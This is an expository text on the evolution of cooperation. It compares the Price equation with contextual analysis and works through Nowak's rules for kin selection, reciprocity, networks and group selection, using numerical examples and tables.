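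The equation also doesn't reveal causes. Suppose a gene protects its bearers from an illness that isn't contagious, so that they leave 12 offspring each while others leave 10, and nobody affects anyone else. One group of 100 has 20 bearers and another has 80. The bearers' share of the population rises from 50% to 54.5%, as it would without groups. But the Price equation attributes 1.6 percentage points of the rise to the between-group part, because the second group has more healthy members and so more offspring, and 2.9 to the within-group part. The philosopher Elliott Sober made this objection in 1984 with an example in which taller organisms are fitter. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, points out that the arithmetic works just as well if an investigator draws the group boundaries arbitrarily.

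Chance can also make an allele's covariance with fitness positive when natural selection hasn't favoured it. In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015), Gardner imagines an allele with no effect that spreads because it happens to be common among individuals who are in better condition for other reasons. To correct for this, he compares only individuals of the same class, such as the same age or sex, and then combines the results.

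He dislikes the comparison between Wilson's groups and Simpson's paradox for the same reason. In the best-known case of the paradox, the University of California at Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The women hadn't caused those rejection rates, whereas the altruists in Wilson's second group did cause its high output.

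Biologists regularly explain causes by partitioning selection into within-group and between-group parts. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of group and multilevel selection. They couldn't place 16 of these, mostly papers about method, in any theoretical tradition. Of the other 78, 46 partitioned selection mainly to give a causal explanation, and only five mainly as bookkeeping. One author made all these classifications, so the exact counts are debatable. The review concludes that a between-group term does not by itself show that selection acted on groups.

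### Contextual analysis

The usual alternative is contextual analysis, which I. Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth brought into evolutionary biology from the social sciences in 1987. It treats the make-up of the group as a property of each member, and fits the equation

fitness = constant + β₁ × (own trait) + β₂ × (group's average trait) + error

β₂ measures how much fitness would change if an individual kept its own trait but lived in a different kind of group. Group selection, on this view, requires β₂ to differ from zero. The change due to individuals is then β₁ times the total variance in the trait, and the change due to groups is β₂ times the between-group variance.

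The table applies both methods to the examples above. All figures are changes in the trait's share of the population.

| | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's two groups | +0.030 | −0.014 | +0.038 | −0.022 | +0.016 |
| Resistance to illness | +0.016 | +0.029 | 0 | +0.045 | +0.045 |
| Wilson's groups, each limited to 100 | 0 | −0.014 | +0.008 | −0.022 | −0.014 |

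Contextual analysis gives a sensible answer for the illness, where β₂ is zero, but a more awkward one for the bottom row. Both groups in that row send 100 survivors into the next generation, so neither outcompetes the other. Contextual analysis still gives a group effect, because an individual of either type does better in the second group, where it has fewer selfish rivals for the 100 places. An altruist there leaves 0.98 surviving offspring on average, compared with 0.92 in the first group.

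In *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (2004), Okasha compared three methods of this kind and found none wholly satisfactory. One detects group selection even where an individual's fitness depends only on its own trait, and the other two detect it even where all groups are equally fit. On balance he prefers contextual analysis. Gardner rejects it as a theory of group selection because it measures the success of individuals and never treats the group as the unit of selection.

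Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about what a trait does. Contextual analysis assumes that the trait changes its bearer's fitness by the same amount in any group. The Price equation, if we read it causally, assumes that the trait determines how well its bearer competes with the other members of its group, so its effect on fitness depends on who those members are. Either assumption can be true of a given species. Thies and Watson argue that observed fitnesses can't show which is true, and that biologists need to intervene experimentally.

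Water striders are insects that live on the surface of streams. Aggressive males get more matings than the other males on their patch, but females leave patches where males harass them. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a 2011 study of mating aggression, used contextual analysis because a by-product of individual selection can appear as group selection in the Price equation. Aggression raised a male's own fitness, but a high average level of aggression in a pool lowered the fitness of the males there.

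*Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* (2025) also applied the method to nearly two decades of records on a free-living mammal, and found selection on the social behaviour of both individuals and groups. Some of the group effects were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple testing. The analysis controlled for age, sex and environmental differences, but because the data are observational, an unrecorded factor, such as better food in some places, could still produce an apparent group effect.

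## Nowak's rules for kin selection, reciprocity and networks

The Price equation breaks down a change that has already happened. To predict whether cooperation will spread, biologists need a model of who meets whom, what they remember, and who replaces those that die. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) gave a very simple model for each of five mechanisms and derived from each a minimum value for *b*/*c*, the ratio of benefit to cost. Four of the mechanisms are kin selection, direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity and network reciprocity. The fifth, group selection, is best treated separately because it needs a model with two levels of competition.

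Nowak's method starts from the payoff table of the cooperation game, where defecting always yields *c* more than cooperating. He works out how a mechanism changes each player's average payoff and puts the results in a new table. He then treats the new table as an ordinary game in a well-mixed population and checks whether cooperators still lose.

| Mechanism | Cooperator meets cooperator | Cooperator meets defector | Defector meets cooperator | Defector meets defector |
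|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *b* − *c* | −*c* | *b* | 0 |
| Kin selection | *b* − *c* | *br* − *c* | *b*(1 − *r*) | 0 |
| Direct reciprocity | (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) | −*c* | *b* | 0 |
| Indirect reciprocity | *b* − *c* | −*c*(1 − *q*) | *b*(1 − *q*) | 0 |
| Network reciprocity | *b* − *c* | *H* − *c* | *b* − *H* | 0 |

Here *r* is relatedness, *w* is the chance that two players meet again, *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation, and *H* depends on the number of neighbours, *k*.

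### Three tests of success

The four payoffs in each row, from left to right, are α, β, γ and δ. Nowak uses three tests, each harder to pass than the one before when defectors can also resist invasion by cooperators.

- Cooperation is evolutionarily stable if α > γ. In a very large population of cooperators, a few defectors then do worse than everyone else and die out.
- Cooperation is risk-dominant if α + β > γ + δ, which means that cooperators do better when they are half of the population. If each type can resist a few of the other, cooperators then win from more than half of the possible starting mixtures.
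- Cooperation is advantageous if α + 2β > γ + 2δ, which means that cooperators do better when they are a third of the population.

The third test concerns the fixation probability, the chance that a single mutant's lineage takes over the whole population. In a population of *N*, a mutant with no effect on fitness has a chance of 1/*N*, because each individual is equally likely to become the ancestor of everyone. Selection favours a lone cooperator if its chance is greater than 1/*N*. The 1/3 in this test is an average of the lineage's frequency in the population, *x*. A lineage that starts with one individual is rare more often than it is common. It visits each frequency in proportion to 1 − *x*, and the average of *x* with those weights is 1/3. The 1/3 result assumes weak selection, meaning that the game changes fitness only slightly.

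If the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors is the same at every frequency of cooperators, cooperators pass all three tests or none. This condition holds under the kin selection and network rules, but not under direct or indirect reciprocity.

### Kin selection

The kin selection row of the table comes from a method that Nowak credits to the biologist Alan Grafen. Suppose that a fraction *r* of each individual's meetings are with relatives of its own type, and the rest are with random members of the population, of whom a fraction *x* cooperate. The average payoffs are

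- cooperator: *r*(*b* − *c*) + (1 − *r*)(*bx* − *c*) = *br* + *b*(1 − *r*)*x* − *c*
- defector: *b*(1 − *r*)*x*

The cooperator's lead is *br* − *c*, whatever the value of *x*. Cooperators win if *r* > *c*/*b*, which is Hamilton's rule. With Wilson's payoffs, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the lead is 1.5 among full siblings (*r* = 1/2) and 0.25 among half-siblings (*r* = 1/4). Among first cousins (*r* = 1/8) it is −0.375, so cooperators lose.

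Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, repeat a story that J. B. S. Haldane said in a pub that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. Relatedness is 1/2 between brothers and 1/8 between cousins, so either group is genetically equivalent to one life, his own. The only witness was the young Maynard Smith, and Nowak and Sigmund wonder how far to trust his memory. They add that kin selection is more likely to work in small groups, because average relatedness in a large group is tiny unless its members are highly inbred.

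Hamilton's rule takes this simple form because *b* and *c* don't depend on what the partner does. Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, drop that assumption and allow any prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Taylor and Nowak add *r* times the partner's payoff to a player's own, as Nowak did in his 2006 article, then rescale. Defectors then win if *r* is below 1/4, and cooperators win if it is above 2/3. In between, the two types coexist, and among full siblings (*r* = 1/2) about two-thirds would be cooperators.

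Grafen's method gives different limits for this game, 1/3 and 1/2, so cooperators would take over completely among full siblings. The two methods agree only when benefit and cost are fixed. Grafen's is safer here because it uses the payoffs players receive in the meetings they actually have.

### Direct reciprocity

Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that unrelated individuals can evolve to help each other if they meet repeatedly. In Nowak's model, two players meet again after each round with probability *w*, so they play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Defectors never help. Cooperators play tit-for-tat, which means they help in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move.

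1. Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round, so each gets (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*).
2. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector pays *c* in the first round and then stops helping.
3. The defector gains *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards.
4. Two defectors get nothing.

A population of tit-for-tat players resists defectors if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

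If *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *w* = 1/2, partners play two rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then get 8 each, more than the 5 that a defector gets from one of them. But a tit-for-tat player gets −1 from a defector, while two defectors get 0 each. If a fraction *x* of the population plays tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat does better than defection only if 8*x* − (1 − *x*) > 5*x*, or *x* > 1/4.

This first-round loss explains why reciprocity needs stricter conditions for the second and third tests. Defection always resists a few tit-for-tat players, however long the game lasts, so reciprocators need to be common enough to meet one another. Longer games lower the necessary share. For *b*/*c* = 5, the three tests require:

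| Test | Condition | Smallest *w* | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionarily stable | *b*/*c* > 1/*w* | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Risk-dominant | *b*/*c* > (2 − *w*)/*w* | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| Advantageous | *b*/*c* > (3 − 2*w*)/*w* | 0.43 | 1.75 |

A lone tit-for-tat player does worse than the defectors around it, even when tit-for-tat is advantageous. Its descendants have to reach the critical share by luck, after which selection favours them. Advantageous means only that they are more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant's descendants would be.

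Relatedness can replace some of the luck that tit-for-tat needs to get started. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, found that a little reciprocity greatly reduces the relatedness that cooperation needs to displace defection. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, unconditional cooperators need *r* above 0.2. If rare tit-for-tat players instead meet their own kind with probability *r*, their average payoff at *w* = 1/2 is 8*r* − (1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is above 1/9. At *w* = 0.9 the threshold falls to 1/41, or about 0.024, so relatives far more distant than cousins could start the process.

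### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in 1979 asked experts for computer programs to play the repeated game. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, which won the tournament against 13 other programs. It then won a second tournament with 63 entries. But these programs never made a move by mistake, and neither do the players in Nowak's derivation.

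Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. The partner retaliates, the first player retaliates in turn, and they alternate defecting until another mistake changes the pattern. Nowak and Sigmund report that in the long run each does no better than if both had tossed a coin for every move. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, that gives each player an average of 2 per round, compared with 4 under steady cooperation.

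Two strategies can correct mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat always helps after the partner has helped, and forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, or 80% with these payoffs. Players of win-stay, lose-shift repeat their last move if it earned *b* or *b* − *c* and switch otherwise. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, earn 0, and then return to cooperating.

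Win-stay, lose-shift corrects mistakes, but it also helps a partner who always defects in every second round, so the defector gains an average of *b*/2 per round. The strategy therefore resists defectors only if *b* − *c* > *b*/2, or *b*/*c* > 2, even if the game never ends. Nowak's rule for an endless game requires only that *b* exceed *c*. That condition is necessary for cooperation, but for many strategies it isn't sufficient.

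Cooperation can also collapse after it appears. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, defectors first took over from a random mixture of strategies. A small cluster of players close to tit-for-tat then displaced them, and generous tit-for-tat replaced that cluster. When nearly everyone cooperates, players who never retaliate do just as well as the rest, so their numbers drifted upwards until defectors could exploit them and the cycle began again. Win-stay, lose-shift players interrupted the cycle for long periods because they keep exploiting partners who don't retaliate, which prevents the drift.

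According to *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), any rate of error above zero removes the whole advantage of repeated meetings in direct reciprocity if players can use only fixed responses to the partner's last move, as in tit-for-tat. If players can also take their own last move into account, as in win-stay, lose-shift, the advantage survives as long as errors are rare.

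*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reached a far more optimistic result by simulating larger populations. Pairs played endless games with occasional errors, and the cost of helping was as high as 95% of the benefit. Populations of 100 swung between cooperation and defection. Under strong selection, populations of 1,000 cooperated nearly all the time, provided that between 0.5% and 5% of individuals switched to a random strategy in each generation. These switches shortened spells of defection, because some of them introduced strategies like tit-for-tat. In large populations they also kept strategies varied, which slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Above 5%, random change overwhelmed selection.

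Many earlier studies now seem to have overgeneralized when they concluded that reciprocity requires helpers to give up little compared with what recipients gain, since most of them used small populations and very low mutation rates. But the new result assumes games that never end, and its 1% chance of trying a random strategy is more realistic for people experimenting than for genetic mutation.

### Indirect reciprocity

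People also help strangers they will never meet again. Helping may still benefit the helper if others hear about it and treat helpful people better. In Nowak's model, cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and they know any given person's reputation with probability *q*. Two cooperators always help each other, so each gains *b* − *c*. A cooperator who meets a defector is fooled with probability 1 − *q*, and so loses *c*(1 − *q*) on average, while the defector gains *b*(1 − *q*). Cooperators resist invasion by defectors if *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

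Suppose *b* = 5, *c* = 1, and people know half of the reputations around them, as they might in a village. Cooperators get 4 from one another and defectors get 2.5 from cooperators, so defectors can't invade. In a city where people know only one reputation in ten, defectors get 4.5 and take over.

Multiplying every payoff in the direct reciprocity row by 1 − *w* turns it into the indirect reciprocity row, with *w* in place of *q*. The values required for the three tests are therefore the same as before, at 0.20, 0.33 and 0.43 for *b*/*c* = 5. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'*, conclude that Nowak's five rules contain only four distinct ways of relaxing the dilemma. Nowak had noted the match between direct and indirect reciprocity in 2006. Although the mathematics is the same, relying on reputation is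 more demanding, because people have to keep track of how others treat one another.

### Where reputations come from

The model assumes that a cooperator who refuses to help a defector keeps a good reputation. But an onlooker may see only the refusal. Under the simplest norm, called scoring, helping always earns a good reputation and refusing always earns a bad one, so cooperators damage their own reputations by refusing defectors. Under another norm, called standing, someone with a good reputation may refuse to help someone with a bad one without damaging their own.

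Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked all 4,096 combinations of a norm for judging others with a rule for acting on the judgments, where reputations are either good or bad. They found only eight that both produce cooperation and can resist every alternative. Standing is among these "leading eight", and scoring isn't. As Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, explain, all eight have four features in common:

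- Good people help good people and keep their good names.
- Anyone who refuses to help a good person gets a bad name.
- A good person may refuse to help a bad one.
- A bad person can recover a good name by helping a good one.

Glynatsi and colleagues worked out exactly when a norm is stable if observers sometimes assign the wrong reputation. The condition is short for stern judging, one of the leading eight norms. Under stern judging, people earn a good reputation by helping those with good reputations and refusing to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing anything else. Let *e* be the chance of a wrong assignment.

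1. Each player is equally likely to be the next to need help or the next to give it, so it can expect one turn as a recipient before its reputation next changes. A good name is therefore worth *b*.
2. Helping a good person earns a good name with probability 1 − *e*. Refusing earns one with probability *e*, by mistake.
3. Helping therefore pays if (1 − 2*e*)*b* > *c*.

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the norm is stable if fewer than 40% of assignments are wrong. An error rate of 10% changes this condition as much as not knowing 20% of reputations changes Nowak's.

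This depends on everyone hearing the same verdict, right or wrong. If people form their own opinions, a mistake can spread. Suppose Anna wrongly believes that Carl is bad and refuses to help him. Everyone who thinks well of Carl now thinks badly of Anna, and those who then refuse to help her look bad to anyone who didn't see what she did. Nowak wrote in 2006 that nobody had found an exact analysis for cases where information is private and incomplete. Glynatsi and colleagues solve the problem of errors but still assume that opinions are shared.

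People can also lie about one another. Nowak and Sigmund think scoring may do well when they do, because someone who judges only acts she has seen can ignore what others say. People followed scoring in some experiments and something closer to standing in others, and the evidence is mixed on whether people think well of those who refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. The rule *q* > *c*/*b* is best read as a minimum for how much people must know about one another's reputations, assuming that most of what they hear is true.

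### Network reciprocity

Cooperators can also survive without memory or reputation if everyone interacts only with a few neighbours. The easiest case is a ring, in which each individual has two. A cooperator pays *c* for each neighbour and gives each of them *b*. At each step a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, with chances in proportion to their fitness. The descendants of one cooperator always form an unbroken block, so only deaths at the edge of the block matter. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1:

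- If the last cooperator in the block dies, the cooperator behind it competes with the first defector outside. Before the death, the cooperator had two cooperating neighbours and a payoff of 2 × 5 − 2 = 8. The defector had one and a payoff of 5.
- If the first defector outside dies, the last cooperator competes with the next defector. The cooperator had one cooperating neighbour and a payoff of 5 − 2 = 3. The defector had none and a payoff of 0.

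The cooperator's payoff is 3 higher in both contests, so the block tends to grow. In general the difference is *b* − 2*c*, and selection favours cooperation on a large ring if *b*/*c* > 2.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, extended this in 2006 to networks where everyone has *k* neighbours. They used pair approximation, a method that tracks how often neighbours are of the same type and ignores larger patterns. When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours. That is worth *b*, and it has paid *c* to each of *k* neighbours, so it leads by *b* − *ck*. Selection favours cooperation if

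*b*/*c* > *k*

In Nowak's table, network structure adds *H* to a cooperator's payoff against a defector and subtracts it from the defector's. For *k* neighbours, with *k* at least 3, *H* = [(*b* − *c*)*k* − 2*c*]/[(*k* + 1)(*k* − 2)]. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and four neighbours, *H* is 1.4. Cooperators then get 4 against cooperators and 0.4 against defectors, while defectors get 3.6 against cooperators and 0 against defectors, so cooperators do better by 0.4 against either type. With six neighbours, *H* falls to 0.79 and defectors do better by 0.21.

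Simulations with 100 and 500 individuals agreed well with the rule, and the agreement was better in the larger populations. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) proves that the rule holds under weak selection in every sufficiently large network where all individuals have *k* neighbours, no matter how many cooperators it starts with.

### Who replaces whom

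The network rule depends heavily on whether birth or death comes first. Suppose that an individual first reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. On the ring, the contest is now between the last cooperator, with a payoff of 3, and the first defector, with a payoff of 5. The defector's payoff is always higher by 2*c*, because it gets as much help from the block as the cooperator does and gives none. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that cooperation can never win under this "birth–death" order, on any network of this kind, however large the benefit.

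Under the earlier "death–birth" order, individuals one step back from the edge also compete, and cooperators there have more cooperating neighbours. If individuals can keep their own strategy instead of copying a neighbour, the condition becomes *b*/*c* > *k* + 2.

A real population may mix the two orders. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier proof that cooperation needs *b*/*c* > *k*/δ if a share δ of the steps are death–birth and the rest are birth–death. With four neighbours, *b*/*c* must exceed 4 if all steps are death–birth, 8 if half are, and 40 if a tenth are.

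The death–birth model fits a forest where seedlings compete for the gap left by a fallen tree, or people who decide to change their habits and look for someone to copy. The birth–death model fits better when successful individuals push their neighbours out. Anyone applying the rule to real animals or people first has to find out which process is at work, which is much harder than counting neighbours.

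### Uneven networks

Most networks are uneven, with a few individuals who have many links. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact threshold for any network under weak selection and death–birth replacement:

(*b*/*c*)* = *t*₂/(*t*₃ − *t*₁)

*t*ₙ is the average time, going back through the family lines of two individuals, until they meet in a common ancestor. The first individual is chosen at random, favouring those with more links, and the second is reached by taking *n* random steps along the network from the first. A small *t*ₙ means individuals *n* steps apart tend to be alike. A cooperator competes for empty places with individuals two steps away. It benefits from its own neighbours, one step away, while its rivals benefit from theirs, who are up to three steps from it. Cooperation therefore needs *t*₃ to be larger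 than *t*₁.

The average number of neighbours can be badly misleading. In a star, where one hub is linked to everyone else and there are no other links, the average is close to 2, so the simple rule gives a threshold of about 2. But no benefit is large enough for cooperation to win there, because *t*₁ and *t*₃ are equal. Joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the threshold to 2.5, and linking the hubs of many stars all to one another lowers it to 1.5, below the average number of neighbours. Allen and colleagues also computed the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. In 29% of them no benefit was large enough, and in the rest the threshold was always above the average number of neighbours.

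Close friendships greatly lower the threshold for cooperation. Suppose each individual in a large network has ten ordinary links and one partner with whom it interacts *s* times as much. The threshold is then (*s* + 10)²/(*s*² + 10). If all links are equal (*s* = 1), it is 11, the same as under the simple rule for 11 neighbours. With *s* = 10 it is 3.6, and with *s* = 30 it is 1.8. A person with hundreds of acquaintances may therefore live in a network that supports cooperation, if most of her dealings are with a few people who also deal mostly with her.

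The pair approximation behind *b*/*c* > *k* assumes an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone, no triangles of mutual neighbours, and weak selection (Wang, Li and Szolnoki 2026, *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*). Exact theory no longer needs the first three assumptions, but mostly still needs weak selection. This matters less when costs are small. In simulations by Allen and colleagues, the exact formula stayed accurate at a fitness cost of 2.5%, the measured cost of one cooperative behaviour in yeast. For strong selection, researchers still depend largely on simulation. The exact calculations also grow quickly with population size, and the largest that Wang and colleagues found in the literature covered about 5,000 individuals.

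*Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) argues against ranking networks by threshold alone, because the threshold gives only part of the information about how well a network supports the emergence of cooperation. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) shows that, for a family of imitation rules in games played by whole groups, the replacement process affects the condition for cooperation only through a single number, so two rules with the same number favour cooperation equally.

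### What counts as a mechanism

Nowak never claimed that his list was complete, and others have proposed additions. *Dynamic utility*, for example, describes a "sixth reciprocity mechanism". Punishment is the most obvious candidate, since people often harm those who cheat even at a loss to themselves. In 2006 Nowak thought it unclear whether punishment alone was a mechanism, because every evolutionary model of it relied on another mechanism, such as indirect reciprocity, group selection or a network. A year later he and Taylor rejected the idea, arguing that punishment only adds a third action to the game, alongside cooperating and defecting. They counted punishing someone for cheating the punisher as direct reciprocity, and punishing someone for cheating others as indirect reciprocity.

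That settles where punishment belongs on the list, but not why anyone pays for it. Like expelling rule-breakers, punishing them is itself altruistic.

Taylor and Nowak also suggested assortment as a principle common to all five mechanisms. Kinship, repeated encounters, reputation and clustering all bring cooperators more help than they would get by chance. But Taylor and Nowak regard assortment as a consequence of a mechanism, so finding it in a population doesn't explain how it arose.

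## Nowak's rule for group selection

Nowak's remaining rule comes from a model that he and the theoretical biologist Arne Traulsen published in 2006. Under it, group selection favours cooperation if *b*/*c* is greater than 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the largest size a group can reach and *m* is the number of groups. Cooperators therefore do better when groups are small and numerous. The derivation is short because Traulsen and Nowak chose a case in which competition within a group ends before competition between groups begins.

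### How the groups grow and split

Each individual plays the cooperation game with the other members of its own group. Its fitness is 1 − *ω* + *ωP*, where *P* is its average payoff and *ω* is the intensity of selection. If *ω* is 0, the game makes no difference to anyone's fitness. As Nowak sets it out, each time step goes like this:

1. One individual from the whole population reproduces. Fitter individuals have a proportionally higher chance of being the one.
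2. Its offspring is of the same type and joins the same group.
3. If the group has now reached its maximum size, it splits in two with a small probability *p*. A randomly chosen group then dies, so the number of groups stays at *m*.
4. If a full group doesn't split, one of its members dies at random.

In the model, only individuals reproduce, and groups compete without fighting. Cooperators who live together have more offspring, so their group fills up and splits more often. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *ω* = 0.01, a group of cooperators splits about 4% more often than a group of defectors. Within a mixed group of ten, however, each defector reproduces about 1.6% more often than each cooperator.

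### Two takeovers

Because groups rarely split, a group nearly always becomes uniform before it does. A single new cooperator's lineage therefore has to take over its own group, and then that group's descendants have to replace all the other groups.

Inside the group, the defectors' lead is *s* = *ω*(*c* + *b*/(*n* − 1)), whatever the mixture. The cooperator's lineage has to climb from one member to *n*, and at each stage a loss is about 1 + *s* times as likely as a gain. The standard formula for such a climb gives a chance of success of 1/[1 + (1 + *s*) + (1 + *s*)² + … + (1 + *s*)ⁿ⁻¹]. When *s* is small, the sum is about *n* + *sn*(*n* − 1)/2, so the chance is

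*φ* = (1/*n*)[1 − *ω*(*b* + *c*(*n* − 1))/2]

The same formula works for groups, except that a group of cooperators has a lead of *ω*(*b* − *c*) instead of a handicap. Its chance of replacing all the others is

*Φ* = (1/*m*)[1 + *ω*(*b* − *c*)(*m* − 1)/2]

The cooperator's overall chance is *φ* × *Φ*. A mutant with no effect on fitness would have a chance of 1/(*nm*). Ignoring the tiny terms in *ω*², the cooperator does better than that if

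(*b* − *c*)(*m* − 1) > *b* + *c*(*n* − 1)

which rearranges to *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/(*m* − 2). When there are many groups, this is practically the same as *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*.

The left side of the inequality is the lineage's gain from competition between groups, and the right side is its loss inside the first group. Group size and the number of groups matter because a small bias has more effect over a longer climb. Here are both sides for *b* = 5 and *c* = 1:

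| Group size, *n* | Number of groups, *m* | Loss within the group | Gain between groups | *b*/*c* needed, simple rule | *b*/*c* needed, fuller formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 36 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 104 | 36 | 11 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 396 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 104 | 396 | 2 | 2.02 |

So selection favours these cooperators in ten groups of ten but not in ten groups of a hundred. With only two groups, no benefit is large enough. (Wilson's altruists gained ground in two groups, but they started as half the population, and his groups differed from the outset.)

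A lone cooperator's lineage will probably die out even when selection favours it. With ten groups of ten and *ω* = 0.01, the lineage has a 9.3% chance of taking over its group, and that group then has an 11.8% chance of taking over the population. Each chance would be 10% for a neutral mutant, so the overall chance is 1.1% rather than 1%.

Nowak also reduces the two levels to a single game. He multiplies the ordinary payoff table by *n*. For the contest between groups, he uses a second table in which cooperators always get *b* − *c* and defectors always get 0. He multiplies this table by *m* and adds it to the first. Dividing the sum by *n* + *m* gives the same four payoffs as his row for kin selection, with *m*/(*m* + *n*) in place of the relatedness *r*. For ten groups of ten, this fraction is 1/2, the relatedness of full siblings. For ten groups of a hundred, it is 1/11, which is less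 than the relatedness of first cousins.

### Migrants

Migration adds one term to the rule. In large groups, a cooperator who moves into a group of defectors has a chance of about (1/*n*)(1 − *ωcn*/2) of taking it over, while a defector who moves into a group of cooperators has a chance of about (1/*n*)(1 + *ωcn*/2). The difference is *ωc*, so each migrant shifts competition between groups towards defection by that amount, while each split shifts it towards cooperation by *ω*(*b* − *c*).

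Since the number of groups is constant, a group splits once in its lifetime on average. If it also accepts *μ* migrants in that time, the cooperators' lead between groups shrinks from *b* − *c* to *b* − *c* − *μc*, and the rule becomes

*b*/*c* > 1 + *μ* + *n*/*m*

In ten groups of ten, one migrant per group lifetime raises the threshold from 2 to 3, and three migrants raise it to 5.

That is very little migration. If a group lasts 200 generations and takes in one migrant every 20 generations, *μ* is 10 and the threshold is 12. In the derivation, groups must split rarely to stay uniform, but groups that split rarely live longer and so take in more migrants. This is probably the most serious obstacle to applying the rule to real animals.

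### Stronger selection

The rule also assumes weak selection, and "weak" is a strict requirement here: *ωcn* and *ω*(*b* − *c*)*m* both have to be well below 1. Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak (2008), in *Analytical results for individual and group selection of any intensity*, extended the analysis beyond this limit. The calculation is simple if fitness is *e* to the power *ωP*. For ten groups of ten, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, a lone cooperator then has these chances:

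| *ω* | Takes over its group | Its group takes over the rest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9.3% | 11.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 33.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 86.5% | 0.04% |

Under strong selection, the cooperator's descendants almost never spread beyond its first group, although *b*/*c* is well above the threshold. A lone defector among cooperators has a far smaller chance of taking over the whole population. At *ω* = 0.5 this chance is about 1 in 140 million, because the defector's descendants usually take over their own group but that group almost never replaces the other nine. In this case cooperation is very hard to establish and much harder to displace, a pattern Cohen and Eshel also found in their long-lasting groups.

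### Groups that die, and groups that stay mixed

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, a random group dies whenever a group splits, so cooperation never protects a group from dying. Nowak calls this "group fecundity selection" and contrasts it with "group viability selection", in which groups of cooperators are less likely to go extinct. The model by Babajanyan and colleagues, in which defectors could help cooperators to survive, is a viability model. It also lets the number of groups change. Traulsen and Nowak fix that number at *m*, which rules out by assumption the possibility that groups of cooperators split too slowly and disappear altogether.

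Other modellers have dropped the requirement that groups become uniform. *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2018) builds on a minimal model by Shishi Luo, in which selection within groups favours defectors and selection between groups favours groups with many cooperators. It derives how strong selection between groups must be, relative to selection within them, for cooperators to coexist with defectors. This condition depends on the balance between the two rates of selection rather than on a single mutant's chance of taking over.

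The outcome also depends on which mix of cooperators and defectors gives a group its highest payoff. If a group does best when everyone cooperates, the most common groups are also the most successful ones as selection within groups becomes very weak. But if a group does best with a few defectors, the most common groups can fall short of the best mix even when selection within groups is very weak. This problem doesn't arise in Traulsen and Nowak's game, because each extra cooperator adds the same amount to the group's total payoff.

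### Splitting as a source of differences

When a mixed group splits, its daughter groups can differ, unlike those of a uniform group, and selection between groups can act on these differences. Burton Simon, Yaroslav Ispolatov and Michael Doebeli studied this effect in *Fission as a source of variation for group selection* (2024). *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) uses the same method of splitting.

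When a group with *w* members of some type splits, the number that go to one daughter group is random, with mean *w*/2 and variance *ρ*²*w*/4. If *ρ* is 1, this is like each member flipping a coin to choose a daughter group. The variance between the daughter groups grows with *ρ*², as long as *ρ* isn't too large.

In a group of 100 that is half cooperators, *ρ* = 1 gives an F_ST of about 0.01, the same as a random split, and *ρ* = 2 raises it to 0.04. A value above 1 means that members tend to leave with others like themselves, as Hamilton suggested friends and relatives do.

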